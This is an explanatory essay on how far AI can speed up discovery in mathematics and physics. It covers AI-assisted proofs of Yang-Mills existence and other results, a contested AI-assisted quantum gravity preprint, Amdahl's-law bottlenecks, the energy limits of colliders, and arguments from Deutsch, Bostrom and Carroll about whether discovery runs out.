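
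### Why mathematics moved first

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents found a case in which the equations break down, and Quanta Magazine reported that the proof-checking software Lean had confirmed the proof. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. According to Huxiu, a computer checked about 17 million lines of proof.

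The computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributes this lead to the way companies train AI systems. A system improves by attempting many problems and learning from the attempts that succeed, so its developers need a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Mathematics and programming provide one, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works.

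The deepest questions in physics have no comparable check. Daniel Harlow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Kagan-Kans that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate for a theory of quantum gravity, and that it is not even clear what the rules would be.

Even the mathematics of a physical theory takes a lot of preparation before Lean can check it, because someone has to write the theory's definitions in a form the program accepts. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues did this in *Formalization of QFT* for the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, in which particles never affect each other, presenting it as a proof of concept. Seven months later, OpenAI had a proof for a theory in which particles do affect each other.

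### The Yang-Mills proof

All the forces in the Standard Model have the mathematical form that Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, but for 70 years nobody had proved that the quantum version of their theory exists. Physicists calculate with approximations. One method replaces space and time with a grid of points and assumes that the results approach definite values as the grid becomes finer. To prove that the theory exists, someone has to show that the approximations approach an exact theory that satisfies a set of basic axioms.

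On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that one of the company's models had done this. The central result concerns pure Yang-Mills theory in four dimensions, which contains force-carrying particles but no matter. For the strong force, these are gluons without quarks. The proof is 1,147 pages long.

OpenAI gave the proof to David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about the strong force, and he formed a committee of five to examine it. The committee said in a statement on 3 November that its main job was to compare the definitions in the Lean version with the standard ones. This was necessary because a computer could confirm that the proof was valid, but people had to decide whether it proved the right theorem. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence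 of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first formal theorem had been slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang-Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

The result settles the first half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The second half, which is still open, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero.

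Most physicists reacted with indifference. Karch wrote on social media that the proof tidied things up for people with mathematical scruples, and that no physicist cared. 4 gravitons explains why the lack of a proof had seldom mattered. Physicists had well-tested approximations and simulations, and would have needed a rigorous proof only to convince sceptics in some disputed case. The proof changes none of the theory's predictions, and decades of experiments had already given physicists far better reasons to trust the theory. A proof that no such theory exists would have been much bigger news, because it would have meant that the Standard Model's account of the strong force must fail somewhere.

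### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity, a problem physicists do care about. The preprint appeared on 25 November, the day the committee reported. Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, credits GPT-6 Astra with much of the help with the work.

The usual method treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime and produces infinities. Chandrasekaran starts instead with light. A flash of light spreads out in a growing sphere, whose history forms a cone in spacetime. All the light converging on a later event forms a second cone. The two cones meet and enclose a region called a causal diamond. In general relativity, data on the boundary of this region determine what happens inside it.

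Those data must satisfy equations called constraints, which on the cones are simple enough to solve exactly, one light ray at a time. Chandrasekaran solves them first and then applies quantum rules only to the quantities that are still free to vary. This method does not require a fixed background spacetime.

The infinities normally come from ripples of ever shorter wavelength. In the new theory, these ripples also focus the light rays that form the cone, and Chandrasekaran calculates that the focusing keeps the total finite. An infinity returns if one expands the calculation in powers of Newton's constant, as physicists usually do. On this account, the infinities result from the method of calculation, not from quantum gravity itself.

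The preprint then derives several results that theorists want from a theory of quantum gravity. A causal diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states. A black hole has the entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s,

entropy = A/(4L_P²)

where A is the area of its horizon, L_P is the Planck length and Boltzmann's constant is 1. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun this is about 10^77. A small correction to the formula agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen. At low energies, the theory gives Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

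Chandrasekaran says that several of the calculations and proofs came out of an exchange with Astra over many months. The exchange used about 400 million tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes), roughly eleven times what Astra used on all 50 TheoPhysEval problems. OpenAI paid for the computing, and the acknowledgements thank "my OpenAI colleagues". A specialist chose the problem and the approach, so the work is not evidence that an AI system can produce such a theory alone.

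The proposal in the preprint covers gravity in empty space and includes no matter or other forces, so it is not a grand unified theory. After the company's leaders shared the preprint, some people online mistakenly announced that AI had found one.

Oppenheim replied the next day that the preprint does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He accepts the classical part, in which Chandrasekaran solves the constraints. But there is more than one way to solve them, and he expects the quantum theory to depend on which is used. He also doubts that this quantum theory would match one built by applying quantum rules first and imposing the constraints afterwards.

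His other objections concern particular steps. General relativity gives the same physics in any coordinates, and a quantum version should too. Oppenheim says that the preprint assumes this property without showing that any theory with it exists. The entropy result relies on an older argument instead of a count of the black hole's microscopic states. It also depends on the claim that a causal diamond has finitely many states, and he thinks the proof of that claim is circular. The derivation of Einstein's equations uses an energy operator that the preprint never constructs.

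Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the preprint against them. They listed 21 and judged that the preprint solved one minor one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work, and he has a rival theory of his own.

Chandrasekaran's own list of open questions supports much of the criticism. The questions include whether other ways of applying quantum rules would give different predictions, and whether imposing the constraints later would change the results. The list also includes a test that has not yet been done, which is to calculate the probability that two gravitons leave at right angles after colliding head-on. The preprint derives a formula for this but does not evaluate it, because the geometry has to be worked out again whenever the ripples change.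 Oppenheim is therefore right that the theory is not established, but whether the gaps can be filled remains open.

Almost all of these doubts are about logic, and more reasoning could settle them.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the proof of finitely many states assume its conclusion? | checking the proof |
| Does the missing energy operator exist? | constructing it, or proving that it is impossible |
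| Does the order of the steps change the predictions? | further calculation |
| How often do two gravitons scatter at right angles? | evaluating the formula |
| Does the theory describe our universe? | measurements on which rival theories disagree |

An AI system could work on the first four questions now, and a bad enough answer to any of them would rule out the theory without an experiment. If the answers were good, physicists would have one more consistent candidate but, as with string theory and loop quantum gravity, no data for choosing it over the others.

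### More ideas and the same experiments

Candidates are likely to accumulate faster. Kagan-Kans describes an explosion of new papers, and Huxiu reports that physicists posted about 30% more preprints in high-energy theory between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. In the previous 20 years, the number had never grown by more than 8% in a year. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who was running 20 sessions at once with 10 to 20 agents in each, thought that many of the new papers were badly written but that their science was probably sound, although nobody has time to read enough of them to be sure.

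Some of the increase in papers may be work that physicists would once have thought too minor to write up. A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain better shows what happens to the extra ideas. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report that the scientists estimated AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the delay moves to later ones such as testing.

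The survey covers science in general, and it came from Google, Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, the first two of which develop AI. The answers show only that backlogs grew while people were using AI, and AI may not have been the cause. Still, this is what one would expect if ideas had become easier to produce but experiments had not become easier to run. In quantum gravity, the backlog had existed for decades before people began using AI.

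AI can also improve experiments. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an optimisation program, not a language model, to look for better versions of LIGO. The program started with a large network of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, and adjusted their properties to reduce the noise in a simulated detector. Many of the layouts looked bizarre to the physicists, who had to work out afterwards why these layouts performed so well.

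The best AI-designed detector layouts outperformed the leading human designs in simulations with realistic limits on the equipment. They could increase the volume of space in which a detector can pick up certain events by as much as 50 times, a gain similar to that from LIGO's five-year rebuild. Someone still has to build the new detector, and LIGO took decades to build.

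## What the limits imply for machine-led discovery

Limits on how fast scientists make discoveries differ from limits on what they can know or what anyone can build, though people often treat all three as a single limit on AI. The time it takes to build a detector slows discovery, but it doesn't make any fact unknowable or any device impossible. Physicists also have to wait for the next supernova in our galaxy, but they will learn from it when it comes. Nobody will ever see past the farthest horizon, but engineers don't need to see past it to build things. The speed of light limits what anyone can build, even though physicists understand it well.

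### How fast discovery can go

Suppose AI accelerates some of the work in a project and leaves the rest as slow as before. If p is the share of the original time that the accelerated work took, and s is how many times faster it becomes, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer gives smaller and smaller gains in speed. If a 30-year project consists of 10 years of thinking and 20 of building and measuring, p is a third. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 21 years. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 20, so AI can speed it up by a factor of at most 1.5.

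| Share of the work that AI accelerates | Speed-up if s = 10 | If s = 100 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Claude reproduced the year-long thesis in 10 hours, which suggests that s is already in the hundreds for some calculations. In the 30-year project, raising s from 100 to a million would save only about five weeks. Design and approval took 10 of the LHC's 28 years, so even if they had been instant, finding the Higgs boson would still have taken 18 years, a speedup of only 1.6. Many scientists report growing backlogs of untested ideas, as one would expect if their p is well below 1.

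The formula describes the wait for a single project. A civilisation with more workers can also run more projects side by side, which lets it make more discoveries a year without shortening the wait for any of them.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses an idea from economics to ask how much greater intelligence helps when something else is scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that would still limit them: the pace of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

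Amodei still expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten. By the formula, even with an s of 100, that requires the parts that AI can't accelerate to take up no more than 9% of the original time. This seems hard to achieve in a field where cells take days to grow and trials take years. Amodei argues that biology has mostly been short of ideas. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of its progress, and that the same few people often make these discoveries, sometimes with little money. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

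Particle physics is his example of the opposite case, a field short of data. He doubts that superintelligence would help physicists much, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. His signs of a shortage of ideas are mostly missing there, since even the cleverest physicists could not have found the Higgs boson without a powerful collider. Those signs are easier to find in laboratory tests of gravity. Physicists were using metal bars to look for gravitational waves in the 1960s, but nobody published the plan for catching a single graviton with one until 2023.

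The unsigned answer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* suggests that an AI system might reduce the time a project spends on experiments by simulating some of them, learning more from each one, running many in parallel, or working at the nanoscale, where things happen fast. These methods would help some areas of physics more than others. Simulation works when physicists know the laws and only need to work out the consequences, but a simulated Planck-energy collision would just reproduce whatever theory the programmer had put in. Smaller experiments don't help a collider either, because its collisions are already almost instantaneous, while building the machine and collecting enough events take years. Running detectors in parallel speeds up the search for proton decay, but it does not help LISA separate two nearly equal frequencies.

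The most promising suggestion for physics is that a fast theorist could search all the routes to an answer and pick the one that needs the least experimentation. For example, entangling two small crystals could test whether gravity is quantum without a high-energy machine.

If better methods make the slow part r times shorter, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1/((1−p)/r + p/s)

For the 30-year project with an s of 100, halving the building and measuring time raises the speed-up from 1.5 to 3, and cutting it to a fifth raises the speed-up to 7.3. Once AI has made the thinking fast, almost all further gains come from r. Robots could help, because a crew that works 40 hours a week leaves a building site idle for three-quarters of the time.

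Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) objects that human imperfections, laws and institutions will slow progress more than Amodei thinks. The history of large physics projects supports this. For example, NASA's budget held up LISA, and faster theorists would not have changed that budget. Amodei agrees that such constraints are strong at first, but expects intelligence to get around most of them over time. Whether it can do so in physics depends largely on how much more a society with advanced AI could afford to build.

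### What a larger economy could reach

If AI systems and robots did most of the work, including making more robots, economies might grow much faster than they ever have. Output takes 234 years to grow a thousandfold at 3% a year, but only 26 years at 30%. Nobody knows whether an economy can grow by 30% a year for decades. If it can, some limits set by resources could be overcome within a lifetime.

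Much of that growth would have to happen away from the Earth. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the planet receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match the sunlight in about 35 years. Since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, the Earth would become uninhabitable well before then.

Space is a good place for a particle collider because it has plenty of room and the vacuum between the planets is better than the one inside the LHC's beam pipe. By the radiation formula, a proton ring the size of the Earth's orbit could reach a collision energy of about 5 × 10^9 GeV, 400,000 times the LHC's, with magnets of only 0.06 tesla. At the price per kilometre of the magnets in Beacham and Zimmermann's lunar ring, the magnets would cost about $26 quadrillion, or some 200 years of the world's present output. Weaker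 magnets should be cheaper, and even the full price would be only about a fifth of one year's output for an economy a thousand times larger.

Such a ring would cover more than a third of the 15 powers of ten between the LHC and the Planck energy. A ring the size of Neptune's orbit, which is 30 times wider than the Earth's, would reach only about three times the energy.

More power has a similarly weak effect. Under Hebecker's rule for proton colliders, the energy needed to make one new particle grows as the cube of its mass. The table applies the rule to a perfectly efficient machine that makes one such particle a year.

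| Energy supply | Heaviest particle (GeV) |
|---|---|
| Shiltsev's limit of 3 TWh a year | 4 × 10^8 |
| All the electricity the world generates now | 8 × 10^9 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 3 × 10^11 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^14 |
| The output of every star in the Milky Way | 1 × 10^18 |

No known design could use the larger energy supplies, because the collider ring around the Sun would already have reached its radiation limit. Even a perfect machine using the Sun's whole output could not make the particles that unified theories predict at 10^16 GeV. The Sun would have to power the collider for 27 trillion years to make a single particle with the Planck mass, but the Sun will run out of fuel in about five billion years.

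Other fields would gain more from the same growth. A rich enough society could spread telescopes across 90,000 kilometres to photograph distant planets, or send probes to the nearest black hole once someone finds it. But it could not give cosmologists a second sky to measure, or make a black hole left by a star evaporate sooner.

Growth can't continue at such rates forever, because of the speed of light. Even a civilisation spreading at almost that speed occupies a volume that grows only as the cube of time. Once it extended 1,000 light-years in every direction, it would need another 1,000 years to occupy eight times the volume. Over those 1,000 years, an economy growing at 3% a year would become seven trillion times larger.

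### Whether important discoveries run out

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks discovery has no end. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in The Marginalian (2011), he writes that progress is unbounded and need not stop in either catastrophe or completion. Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* reports Deutsch's view that only the laws of physics can prevent people from creating knowledge.

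*The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of notes on Deutsch's book, quotes his main argument that any physical change someone might want to make, in a given time and with given resources, is either against the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. He reasons that if a change stayed impossible however much people knew, its impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and some law would have to explain it.

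Deutsch's principle is less optimistic than it sounds because of its condition about time and resources. A civilisation with one star can't make a Planck-mass particle in a proton collider before the star dies, and Deutsch can accept that, because the laws forbid it under those conditions. His principle is compatible with both limits in principle and limits of resources. It excludes only barriers that come from the scientist's mind, and the 2026 argument doesn't rely on those.

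He goes further in telling Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". Whether space is infinite seems worth understanding, but the horizons will probably prevent anyone from finding out. Progress could be endless and still never answer certain questions, just as someone could list even numbers for ever without reaching an odd one.

Deutsch also doubts that physics will end in a final theory, because he expects deeper theories to reveal deeper problems. He adds that a deeper theory need not be about smaller constituents. If so, some fundamental discoveries may not need high energies. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* explains that physicists now treat the Standard Model as the low-energy limit of some deeper theory, and that this leaves room for different views of what is fundamental. Deutsch's 1985 work on quantum computers is an example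 of a deep result that used quantum mechanics from the 1920s and needed no new particle.

In a passage from *Deep Utopia* quoted by steve.blog (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the world will probably be most interesting around the time people develop superintelligence. It might stay that way for a decade or so and then become far duller than even the stagnant periods of history, because scientists may by then have made the most important discoveries. In a review of the book, Hammerton (2024) notes that Bostrom explores ideas and hedges on several key questions, so he may not be firmly committed to this one.

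In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggested that people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later, since "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity." Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes another way science could run down, in which everything still undiscovered might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI system with a brain the size of Jupiter to interpret its results.

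Bostrom's forecast is about the importance of discoveries, so an endless supply of new ideas would not by itself refute it. The reviewer at steve.blog calls the forecast false because new ideas combine old ones and the number of combinations has no upper limit. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 sets of all sizes, but most combinations are worthless. Suppose the nth discovery is worth 1/n as much as the first. The total value then grows without limit but very slowly, so the first million discoveries are together worth 14.4 times as much as the first one, and the second million add only 0.7 times as much. If the nth is worth 1/n², the total never exceeds 1.65 times the value of the first, even if the discoveries never stop.

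Nobody knows which of these patterns is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between fields. Bostrom's forecast is most plausible for the basic laws, because there are probably few of them and each can be discovered only once, and much less plausible for what people can do with those laws.

### What medicine and engineering need from undiscovered physics

The physics that nobody can reach may have almost no practical use. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already know all the basic laws behind everyday life. He means the Standard Model and general relativity for weak gravity, which covers everything except black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars.

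Carroll starts from the range of energies at which physicists have tested these laws. He takes 100 GeV as a safe figure for collisions between the constituents of the LHC's protons. Everyday processes involve far less energy. Breaking a carbon-carbon bond takes 3.6 electronvolts, and fusing a deuterium nucleus with a tritium nucleus releases about 0.018 GeV. He puts the upper limit of everyday physics at 1 GeV to leave a margin.

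If an effective theory describes the world at these energies, the known laws can be wrong about everyday matter in only two ways. The known particles could behave differently than the laws predict, or there could be particles or forces that nobody has noticed.

The first kind of error should be tiny. By the (E/Λ)² rule for the effects of heavy particles, new physics at 100 GeV would change chemistry, which involves energies of roughly 10 electronvolts, by about one part in 10^20. New physics at the Planck energy would change it by less than one part in 10^54.

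An unknown particle could affect ordinary matter only by interacting with it. If it can bounce off an electron, quantum field theory implies that a collision between an electron and a positron can create it, along with its antiparticle. Such particles would have made the Z boson decay faster than LEP observed. LEP's measurement corresponds to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and physicists know of three. Carroll concludes that below about 40 GeV there are no unknown particles that interact with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, on average, only about one interacts with the atoms of a person's body in a lifetime.

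Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these must be rare, or their combined gravity would exceed that of dark matter. There can be at most about one 1,000 GeV particle in every three litres of space, whereas a litre of water contains 3 × 10^25 molecules. Experiments have also excluded any new force stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but it would still be only 10^-27 times as strong as electromagnetism.

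Carroll suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics that anyone put to use in technology was the pion, in 1947. Engineers have since relied on better ways to manipulate particles and forces that physicists already knew. Neutrinos, first detected in 1956, may be a small exception, because physicists have used them to monitor nuclear reactors from outside. But undiscovered particles probably either decay almost at once or barely interact with matter, so it is hard to see what anyone could make from them.

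Carroll does not claim that knowing the laws explains everything made of atoms. An exact description of 300 quantum particles with two states each takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody had predicted high-temperature superconductors when two researchers discovered them in 1986, although physicists had known the laws these materials obey for about sixty years. Chemists estimate that about 10^60 small molecules might be suitable as drugs. A robot that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10^26 by now.

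Complexity therefore leaves an enormous amount to discover, and intelligence helps because nobody can try every possibility, but it helps more with some problems than others. Amodei points out that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions of a chaotic system only slightly. In the inner solar system, for example, a small error in the planets' positions grows about 2.7-fold every five million years, so measuring the positions a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 35 million years.

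Unknown physics could also bring practical surprises. Carroll lists ways his argument might fail, such as a force that depends on how matter is arranged, and so acts in a brain but not in a melon made of the same particles. There is no evidence for such a force. A more serious gap is that his argument covers only what affects everyday life now, and a particle too rare to do that might still be useful to someone who collected it. Many unified theories predict that a magnetic monopole would make protons decay on contact without being used up. A supply of monopoles could therefore release most of the energy in ordinary matter, around 250 times as much per kilogram as fusion does. Nobody has found a monopole, so this possibility is only a reason not to treat Carroll's conclusion as certain.

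### Forecasting what AI could do

If Carroll is right, colliders' inability to provide data on quantum gravity does little to limit how powerful AI could become. A system that never learned what happens at the Planck energy could still cure diseases, design new materials or create a dangerous virus, because all of these depend on known physics. The same argument counts against forecasts that AI will soon find a new force to exploit or a way to travel faster than light.

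Known physical laws limit what AI systems can build, but today's technology is far below most of those limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. The best AI chips perform a few trillion operations per joule. If each operation erases about a thousand bits, engineers could improve efficiency roughly 100,000-fold before reaching this limit, and some computers could in theory avoid it by erasing less. People's power use is also far below the Sun's output, which is about 20 trillion times as large.

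The bottleneck formula suggests that how soon AI could approach such limits depends on the field. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for an experiment, while biologists usually do and particle physicists may wait decades. AI research has bottlenecks too, such as the time it takes to build chip factories and run large training experiments. Amodei expects AI to help create more powerful AI, but with less effect than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit what the better systems could achieve.

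In fundamental physics, even the amount of thinking left to do is hard to estimate. Kagan-Kans notes that the biggest questions are so open that nobody can tell how quickly AI will help with them. For a while, AI may simply free physicists from calculation to spend more time on concepts, as earlier generations did.
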